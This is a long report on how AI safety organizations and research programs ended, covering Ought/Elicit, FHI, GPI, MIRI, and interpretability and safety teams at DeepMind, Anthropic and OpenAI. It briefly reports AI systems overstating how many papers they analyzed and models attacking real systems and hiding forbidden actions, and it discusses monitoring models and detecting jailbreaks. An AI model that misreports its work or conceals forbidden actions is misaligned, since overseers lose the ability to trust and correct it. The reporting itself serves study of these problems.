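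The mission statement has changed only a little. In 2022 the aim was to automate and scale open-ended reasoning, and in 2026 it was to radically improve reasoning for high-stakes decisions. Both statements are broad enough to fit almost any useful research tool, so they are a poor test of whether the alignment purpose survived.

A better test is Elicit's list of two specific contributions to AI safety, published in October 2023, soon after the spin-off. Elicit said it would help people reason well about important decisions, including decisions about AI, and that it would pioneer process supervision. It expected customers to learn that they could demand transparent systems, and it expected the companies that build the underlying models to come to support this.

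Elicit's product still uses process supervision. Its research agent writes a short program in a language Elicit designed, and the software runs every step. If a user asks for the same check on 10,000 documents, each document gets the same treatment. Stuhlmüller described asking several AI systems to analyze about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asking how many they had really analyzed. Some replied that they had not done all 100. This is an anecdote from someone selling the alternative, but the failure is familiar, and running fixed steps is a sensible remedy.

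This is very different from the original plan, though. IDA was a method for training AI systems to stay safe as they become more capable. Elicit mostly controls how customers use models that other companies have trained on outcomes. The team has also given the models more freedom. The product once followed a fixed sequence of searching, screening and summarizing, but in 2025 the team began rebuilding it around agents that plan their own steps.

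There is little sign of the hoped-for influence on the large AI companies. Stuhlmüller guessed in 2026 that these companies do little to evaluate the process their models follow, as opposed to the final output. He noted that Anthropic had recently launched a feature for structured workflows with properties similar to Elicit's, but did not suggest that Anthropic got the idea from Elicit.

Elicit still aims to help with decisions about AI, but this is mainly a plan. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an update to investors, says that the company wants to be involved when national agencies and leading AI companies make decisions. It also discusses existential risk from misaligned AI at some length and says that society is not on track to deal with it. Because Elicit wrote this for investors, it probably hasn't kept the alignment language only to please its old donors.

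For now, Elicit sells mostly to pharmaceutical firms. By June 2026 it was working with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies. The best market it had found was health economics, which includes estimating whether a drug is worth its price. Elicit conceded that this work is in significant part about persuading authorities to accept a drug, and that it is not the most central field for managing the arrival of powerful AI. It plans to prove the product there and then expand into policy and government. That is a reasonable commercial strategy, but the same update gives a median forecast of about 2030 for AI that could replace human AI researchers, so Elicit may not have much time to carry it out.

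In 2022, responding to the worry that Elicit might speed up dangerous AI research, the Ought team promised to focus on supporting safety research, especially conceptual work. The team admitted that it was not yet doing this very well. Four years later, Elicit's main market was drug companies, and the company mentioned alignment decisions in describing its plans chiefly as an example of problems harder than the ones it had started with.

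The founders still seem to care about the risks that led them to start Ought, and the product still uses design ideas developed there. But almost nothing remains of the research program on whether those ideas could align a very capable AI system. Donors who gave to Ought because its tool would improve human reasoning got roughly what they paid for, but those who wanted to find out whether factored cognition works did not get an answer. The charity could one day use its Elicit shares to take up the question again.

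### Spin-outs that followed no failure

A team can also leave its parent organization while its research is going well, as METR did in the same month. In 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) hired Beth Barnes and began to incubate ARC Evals, a team that explored how outsiders could test the most advanced AI models. Christiano kept working on theory. PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR* reproduces the team's September 19, 2023 announcement that it was leaving ARC. The team became a standalone nonprofit and soon took the name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

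Ought lost most of its staff and almost all of its activity when Elicit left, whereas ARC kept its founder and original research direction when it separated from METR, a team that had always done different work. METR also stayed a nonprofit, so its staff did not have to reconcile its mission with shareholders' interests.

Luthien's conversion to a public benefit corporation in 2026 looks more like Elicit's, but it happened at the start of the work, before any results could have disappointed anyone. The founders wanted to release products while the use of AI coding agents was growing quickly, and Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. They agreed with each donor separately on what would happen to existing grants.

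Luthien's founders also wrote a safeguard into the company's charter by creating a board seat for a director elected by an outside "mission guardian". They then postponed the appointment without setting a deadline, and their own shares carry seven votes each. For now, Luthien's mission depends mainly on the founders and the pledges they have signed. Apollo, which converted the same month Luthien's accelerator program began, reserved two board seats for independent directors and kept its nonprofit for field-building. Ought's donors have a different protection, because a charity with its own board owns part of Elicit and can spend any returns on research the company has no reason to do.

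## Why did the Future of Humanity Institute close?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is probably the best-known closure in the field. It closed because its host, the University of Oxford, stopped employing its staff. It did not run out of money, as Arkose and the Center for AI Policy did, and its staff did not leave together to build a product, as Ought's did.

### From three years to nineteen

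The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future. Its best-known subject was existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, paid for the first three years as part of a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics.

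*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history. Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and he warned readers that his report would be neither unbiased nor complete. By his account, the Oxford Martin School extended its support several times, giving £1.3 million by 2012 and then another £1.2 million for a program on future technology. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills.

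AI became a main subject at FHI around 2011, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the risks of AI far more capable than people. Much larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

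According to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### How a host can close a group that has donors

FHI was part of the university, not a separate legal entity, so it could not employ anyone or accept a grant by itself. It left much of the £13.3 million unspent, at first because the faculty had too little administrative capacity to handle the hiring and later because of the freeze. Even before the freeze, FHI had found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from disciplines other than philosophy.

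The institute's employment policy made the freeze more damaging. Since Oxford makes it almost impossible to fire anyone, FHI hired people for two or three years at a time and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also meant FHI needed a steady supply of new staff. Suppose Plumbline's nine researchers have three-year contracts, three of which end each year. If the university blocks renewals and new hires, the group will have no researchers left within three years, without any dismissals and however much money its charity holds.

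FHI's freeze was looser than that, because the faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions. Even so, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level by June 2022, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter by a journalist who interviewed many of the staff.

A host can also stop a group from using money that donors have already offered. Early in the pandemic, an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, led a successful project to forecast the spread of COVID-19. A donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts that could have warned of a second wave, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project needed outside software engineers. After both the funder and the university had approved another small grant, FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it.

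In 2019, FHI's staff brainstormed threats to the institute, and many of them suggested administrative trouble of this kind. They later discussed handing management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university altogether. Many were reluctant to give up their Oxford association. The talks with physics failed, and staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging them, though they have published no evidence. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024).

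### What the two sides have said

In his report, Sandberg blames the institute's troubles in its last years on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also describes FHI's own failures. The institute did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty. It made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. As it grew, it did not replace its informal early structure with a better one. None of these failures concerns the research. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg conceded one possible intellectual fault, that the staff shared a model of the future that may have needed more challenge. He still thought FHI had closed because it "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture".

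Bostrom gives a similar explanation but puts less of the blame on FHI. He told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring one person to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person 40 years later, while FHI needed to change its research quickly. He also spoke of "pressure to conform", according to the student newspaper Cherwell.

Former colleagues were more critical of the management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The known offenses are small: staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, traveled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the bill. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's program for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated poorly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.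 The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was poorly received.

These quarrels reflected a disagreement about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also grown larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, which could have made the faculty uncomfortable even without any hostility toward FHI.

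Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In a statement that Ough prints in full, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI as part of that process. It acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him more specifically that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

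That reason is plausible, since Sandberg also describes a faculty that could not keep up with the hiring. But it fits the timing poorly, because FHI was much smaller in late 2023 than in 2020 and should have been easier to manage. It had lost its most experienced administrator by then, though, so more of the remaining work may have fallen on the faculty. Even so, one faculty's lack of capacity would not explain why the university closed the institute instead of moving it to another faculty.

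### Did the controversies matter?

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was likely to release it. In it he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

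FTX had gone bankrupt a few months before the email. The exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been planning large donations to causes close to FHI's, and some FHI staff had spent part of the previous summer traveling between Oxford and his base in the Bahamas.

Neither affair can explain the freeze, which began about two years earlier. Several staff members said relations began to worsen in 2018, when the faculty got a new chair. The timing doesn't rule out an effect on the decision about contracts, which the faculty made within months of the investigation. Bostrom asked whether the email had played any part and says the university told him it had not. The email and FTX probably had some effect on how willing people at Oxford were to defend the institute, but FHI was already shrinking by then and may well have closed without them.

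The university has never publicly said why the freeze began, what FHI could have done to end it, whether the faculty doubted the quality of the research, or what happened to the unspent grant money. The former faculty chair declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions by resending the same short statement. As a result, nearly everything known about the dispute comes from people who worked at FHI or sympathized with it. These people agree on the main events but are guessing about the faculty's motives.

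### What survived

FHI's most successful team, the Governance of AI Program, left before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe set it up in 2017, and it grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 it became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape the faculty's restrictions. Sandberg reports that it has had great success since. That success, once the team could hire and raise money freely, is the best evidence that the university was holding FHI back. But by then AI governance was attracting much more interest than most of FHI's other subjects, so the rest of the institute might not have done as well alone.

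No other spin-out took a large part of the staff. The remaining researchers went to different places:

- Toby Ord, one of the longest-serving researchers, and Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that is independent of the university. MacAskill, in *Nonprofits*, describes its subject as the transition to a world with superintelligent AI.
- Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he hoped its Mimir Centre could become something like FHI for northern Europe.
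- Stuart Armstrong, an early technical safety researcher, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI.
- Bostrom left academia and continued to write.

Others had left years earlier and continued working on FHI's subjects elsewhere. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started in 2012. Jan Leike, who worked on technical safety at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic.

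Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy was also still willing to host research on the future of AI, though not the institute itself. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI.

### Did the field still need it?

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized academic centers now work on topics that were once marginal in a single philosophy department. On this view, FHI had done its job. Sandberg says its usual method was to find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it, and then let it go. Ord said in a farewell speech that perhaps nothing would replace FHI, and that perhaps this was okay. A friend of Sandberg's suggested that all organizations should close after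 20 years and start again only if they are still useful.

Sandberg was glad that FHI "did not live past its time", but he also believed it could have achieved far more. He stressed its value as a meeting place, where newcomers picked up ideas and older staff remembered what others had already tried. This value is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a list of publications, and it is lost when the staff scatter, even if they all find good jobs.

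The successors mostly took over topics that FHI had already found, and few of them are tasked with finding new ones. In its last years the institute started a program to study whether AI systems could be sentient and what that would mean for ethics and policy. More people now take the subject seriously, which suggests that FHI had not run out of useful ideas. Ough argues that without FHI, people would still have taken up AI governance and digital sentience, but later and with fewer trained people. That seems right, and a delay of a few years could matter a great deal in such a fast-moving field.

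But Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks much of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to the understanding of global risk. She objects to treating risks from AI, disease and climate change as separate problems, when the same institutions and incentives may produce all of them. If she is right, the field lost less than FHI's admirers believe. Seth Baum, who works at another institute on catastrophic risk, considers FHI's picture of a single AI that takes over the world outdated, though he credits the institute with serious research.

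By 2024 the field probably didn't need FHI for AI governance or technical alignment, since many other groups were working on them. But it probably did lose a good place to explore questions that nobody else was yet paid to study. Most of that loss came before the official closure, as junior researchers left during the freeze and the seminars tailed off. When the faculty closed FHI in April 2024, only a small group remained, one of whom learned of the decision from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back.

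### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), also at Oxford, seemed for a while to show how FHI could have survived. It used philosophy, economics and later psychology to study how to do the most good. It began in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. GPI shared some of FHI's donors and its interest in the far future, but it worked more conventionally and published many papers in academic journals. Ough mentioned it in both his article and his book chapter as a similar group that had survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy.

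The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI. On its closing page, GPI lists its publications and says it expects interested researchers to continue many threads of the work, but it gives no reason for the closure. There seems to be no public explanation elsewhere.

GPI may have closed for lack of money, but the available records don't settle this. Open Philanthropy followed its April 2020 support with a four-year grant of £2.39 million. Some time after February 2023, it recommended two more grants, worth £2.4 million together, paid through the university and an outside charity. A major donor was therefore still supporting GPI in its later years, though this doesn't show that anyone had offered to pay for the period after July 2025. The university may have wanted GPI to end, or GPI's own leaders may have decided to stop.

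GPI's closure had no stated reason, so it would be speculation to conclude from two closures so close together that Oxford had turned against this kind of research. GPI's closure does weaken the argument that FHI would still exist if it had published in better journals and kept up with its paperwork.

### Was this a failed direction?

A failed research direction was not the reason FHI closed. FHI never depended on one approach to making AI safe, so no single negative result could have removed its reason to exist. Its researchers wanted to continue, and clearly would have if they had been given two more years of funding and permission to hire. The faculty may privately have thought the research poor. An academic from another Oxford department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". But the university praised the work in its public statement, and a low opinion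 among philosophers would not show whether FHI's ideas about AI were correct.

The institute had given up a research direction once before and survived easily. In its first years it worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as using technology to improve memory or intelligence. By about 2010, after many papers and several workshops, its researchers had concluded that enhancement would probably matter much less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. Academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement, so the institute could probably have kept working on it. Most of the institute moved to the new subjects, while Sandberg and a few others continued some of the old work.

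## How do research programs end inside organizations that stay open?

Alignment programs often end while the organization keeps its name and staff and moves on to other subjects, as the Future of Humanity Institute did when it gave up most of its work on human enhancement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed direction several times, and in 2020 its leaders wrote that their biggest research program had largely failed. Ought and the groups that closed for lack of money wrote nothing as direct about their own work.

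### What MIRI was trying to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to making such systems safe. By MIRI's own account, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in existential risk and better reasoning. In 2013 it made agent foundations research its main work.

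Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to reason and pursue goals when it is part of the world. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it has to predict, whereas textbook theory treats an agent as separate from its world, like a chess player sitting outside the board. The real system is also much smaller than the world, may be able to rewrite its own program, and may have parts that work against each other.

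One of MIRI's best-known results, logical induction, deals with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory doesn't allow a guess about whether the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is a 7, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and an ideal reasoner would already know it. A reasoner with limited time should say the probability is about 10%, and logical induction describes how such a reasoner could make sensible estimates and improve them. MIRI's researchers use the name "tiling" for another problem, which concerns an AI system that can build its own successor. The system needs grounds for trusting the successor to keep certain safety properties, even though it can't predict in detail what something more intelligent will do.

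Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of this research in *2018 Update* (2018) as "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about alignment without constantly talking nonsense. The research doesn't give developers a method for building a safe system. Yudkowsky compared the state of the field to planning a Moon landing before anyone had worked out Newtonian mechanics or calculus.

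In 2017 MIRI started a second program, which soon became its largest. Developers make modern AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers in a huge network to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism or fully understands it. MIRI hoped to find a different basis for powerful AI that people could understand and direct from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and recruited engineers as well as mathematicians. They did not expect to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost.

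MIRI kept nearly all of this work private, partly because it feared that publishing would help others build dangerous AI. Donors and other researchers therefore had little to judge it by. Soares conceded that, for now, people would have to recognize its progress mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He was still optimistic, writing that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

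### The verdict of 2020

Two years later the program's leaders gave up on it as their main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the program had "largely failed, in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope" to keep focusing on it. A year earlier MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

Soares did not know why MIRI's research had failed. He thought the team might have carried out the work badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be wrong. If the team made mistakes, another team could try again. If the subject is too hard, another team would need much more time, and if the theory is wrong, nobody should try again. MIRI published so little of the work that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

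He was clearer about the deadline for alignment research, which he thought was when somebody built AI with general human-level abilities. He thought a program too slow to meet it was not worth continuing, even if it might eventually succeed. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, but they stopped working on it because they thought they could spend the time on something better.

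MIRI did not end this research for lack of money. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. It expected to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021 anyway, so it could have paid for at least another year of the same research. It also decided against a formal winter fundraiser, partly because of the support it had received and partly because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid. MIRI is therefore unlikely to have invented a new plan to please donors.

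After the decision, some staff left because their skills no longer fit, some tried to rescue the old program, and others moved to new experiments. The agent foundations team stayed and kept publishing. The failed program's own researchers judged that it had failed, but it was only one of MIRI's two main programs.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing up its views. Its yearly spending fell from a high of $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to MIRI (2024). No new research program replaced the old one.

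In 2023 MIRI's leaders turned their attention to the public. The organization announced that Malo Bourgon had become chief executive and that technical research was no longer its top priority. In January 2024 Bourgon published a strategy update that ranked policy first, communications second and research third. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

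Bourgon gave two reasons. The leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about public opinion. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than any other plan he knew of.

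One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote to the MIRI update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that it should hire more people to run experiments. She expected more to come from persuading AI companies and government scientists with technical evidence than from "hoping for substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. MIRI deserves credit for publishing her disagreement alongside the decision.

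MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained in a newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in time. Senior managers had considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, before deciding it was best to part ways.

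This ending differs from the one in 2020 because only the managers had given up on the work. The team's members planned to continue it independently, and the managers reported no finding against the theory. On this evidence, agent foundations doesn't count as a failed direction, though it clearly lost the confidence of the people who paid for it.

A reader of the newsletter asked why MIRI didn't keep a small team going. The reader argued that a halt is useful because it gives people time to work out how to build AI safely, so slow theoretical research would become more valuable if MIRI's campaign succeeded. Someone from MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. This suggests that they had doubts besides the deadline, but the newsletter mentioned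 no others.

### What the change cost the researchers

MIRI described the closure as "parting ways" with the team, while Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024), he said he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not secured new funding. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone to the internal discussions that led to the closure, and then to grant applications and job searches.

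He set up a page where people could support his research with monthly payments. The response was friendly, and somebody soon signed up for the $500 tier, but a commenter estimated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his original top level to make a salary. People inside and outside MIRI had told him, presumably sincerely, to carry on with roughly the same research, but this encouragement didn't come with a salary.

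Demski's years of secret work made things harder and left him feeling somewhat burned out. He struggled to see how research that nobody could read would affect the future. The idea at MIRI had always been that something would happen if the team produced a good enough result, but it was unclear to him what. Unlike some people at MIRI, he also thought secrecy had slowed the research by cutting it off from criticism. Researchers looking for a job also can't use private work as evidence of their ability, although Demski had published enough to be well known in the field.

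One commenter drafted an open letter against the decision, then changed their mind after talking to the team's researchers. An independent group could raise its own money and set its own agenda, which seemed healthier than staying under managers who had no hope in the research. The team had not yet agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely first step was an umbrella organization for individual researchers.

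### MIRI's money after the pivot

The accounts show how far the organization changed. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 3.25 | 1.76 |
| Outreach | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Management and general | 1.45 | 2.01 |
| Fundraising | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Total | 6.48 | 7.66 |

Research fell from half of MIRI's spending to 23%. Advertising rose from $250 to about $350,000 in the year that Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Alignment research probably fell more steeply than the table shows, because the research line seems to include most of the work of a newer team that studies how governments could monitor and halt AI development. That December, MIRI (2025) described two teams to donors, one for communications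 and one for governance.

MIRI funded most of the transition with its reserves. In 2024 it received only about $0.6 million in contributions and grants, and its net assets fell from $19.7 million at the start of that year to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. The reserves came largely from donations in 2020 and 2021, when MIRI still described itself as a research organization looking for a new approach. Without these reserves, its leaders would have had to persuade donors to back the advocacy before trying it.

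MIRI did not know whether its old donors would support its new direction. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). More than half of the roughly 350 donors were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money raised from individuals. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI estimated that its reserves had roughly tripled.

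By mid-2026, MIRI was running a daily news service on AI, placing its leaders in television and podcast interviews, and campaigning for a global halt, according to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). Its governance team had six new papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. Yet the notes to its 2025 accounts still describe its method as research into "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior". As with Ought, anyone who relied on the formal description would think the old program was still going.

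### How DeepMind tested its own method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, gave up a research priority after public tests that other people could repeat. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside an AI model. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas, so people learn very little by reading them directly.

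A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller tool that researchers train to rewrite the list in a more readable form. It might represent 4,000 numbers with about 50 active features out of 60,000 possible ones, then rebuild the original numbers from those 50. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognize, such as a mention of a city or a request for something harmful. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's team listed scaling this tool to larger models as one of its two main goals.

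The team then tested whether the features were useful for a real task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, even when users disguised it with a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safety training). The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. A detector built on a few readable features should have had an advantage on the new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

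For comparison, the team used a linear probe, a very simple detector that multiplies each of the original numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The probe worked almost perfectly, and the detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse. After this and other work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders less priority "for the moment".

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which adds to the weak evidence from a single task. They looked for situations where sparse autoencoders should help, such as spotting misleading patterns or poor-quality data. The autoencoders often looked good at first, but when the researchers tried hard to find a simple alternative, it did about as well. Two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper, so the two results were not fully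 independent.

Later work found a possible reason. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. This can happen because different sets of features can add up to the same data, just as 4 and 8 have the same sum as 5 and 7.

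Sparse autoencoders may still be useful. A linear probe can find only what researchers have already collected examples of, while a list of features might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledged that the tool could help with other tasks. But the team had tested it on an important task, with a fair comparison, and it performed worse. That result is a much stronger reason to move people to other work than any evidence available to outsiders in MIRI's case.

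In December 2025 the team went further. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would choose specific safety problems on which it had an advantage and measure its progress by experiment. Engels had helped lead the study that found so little benefit from sparse autoencoders, and he went on to co-write this paper, so the negative result doesn't seem to have hurt his career.

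### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move a year later, with less emphasis on failure. Its main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on December 3 that the team now favored work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

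Most of his reasons concerned what the company needed. Anthropic and other developers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to investigate why. People who study a model's internal activity are a natural choice to work out what it was "thinking" when it acted.

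Another reason Lindsey gave is that the old aim, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, has proved difficult to reach. Tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text have made better progress, and Anthropic already uses them in its monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defense. So the old direction was partly disappointing and partly less urgent than the alternatives. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, but a team close to fully understanding its models would probably have finished that work first.

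### OpenAI's teams and the lack of any finding

Several safety teams at OpenAI have broken up without anyone reporting a result that counted against their research. OpenAI started the Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and, according to the MIRI newsletter's summary, complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

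Leike was a departing manager with a grievance, so his account is one side of a dispute. But nobody at OpenAI answered that the research had failed, and he went on to do alignment work at Anthropic. The team's ending resembled the Future of Humanity Institute's more than MIRI's. Oxford controlled the institute's hiring and OpenAI controlled the Superalignment team's computers, so each could stop the work without judging its quality. The losses went beyond that team. A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

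OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. Despite its name, the team was not testing an approach to making AI safe. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist".

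People still disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team ended. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026. A spokesperson denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

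The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both accept that senior people in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity, and no one seems to have lost a job. OpenAI regards people with a common boss as a team, while Constantin's article emphasizes that no single group now looks at all the risks together. More importantly, the public reports don't show whether anyone still has the time and authority to compare the risks and recommend against releasing a model.

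The dispute came a few weeks after a larger reorganization. OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). It was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. Companies reorganize often, so a team's disappearance from the organization chart is very weak evidence about its research. But a reorganization can end the research if the people with the relevant skills scatter or spend their time on the next product.

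### Why some programs end without an explanation

MIRI and DeepMind are unusual because they announced their disappointments. Most abandoned work stops appearing without an announcement. In a 2023 index of active alignment research, the "shallow review", Gavin Leech and colleagues complained that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". Leech found that the active research agendas had changed completely since he entered the field five years earlier.

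Their index could not fix this, because it included only work that at least one person had recently been doing, so programs that had ended appear in it by accident, if at all. For instance, the entry on training models to behave well mentions Redwood Research's "defunct" work on making models harmless but doesn't explain what happened to it, so a newcomer with the same idea would have to find someone who remembered.

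Unpublished work is the hardest to recover. When researchers have released nothing, announcing that they've stopped would puzzle people, and explaining why would mean revealing what they had decided to keep private. In 2020, MIRI published what it had concluded about its unpublished research, but not the evidence. When the agent foundations team left four years later, MIRI gave the departure three paragraphs in its newsletter, and a reader asked for a full review of the team's program, whose results were mostly public.

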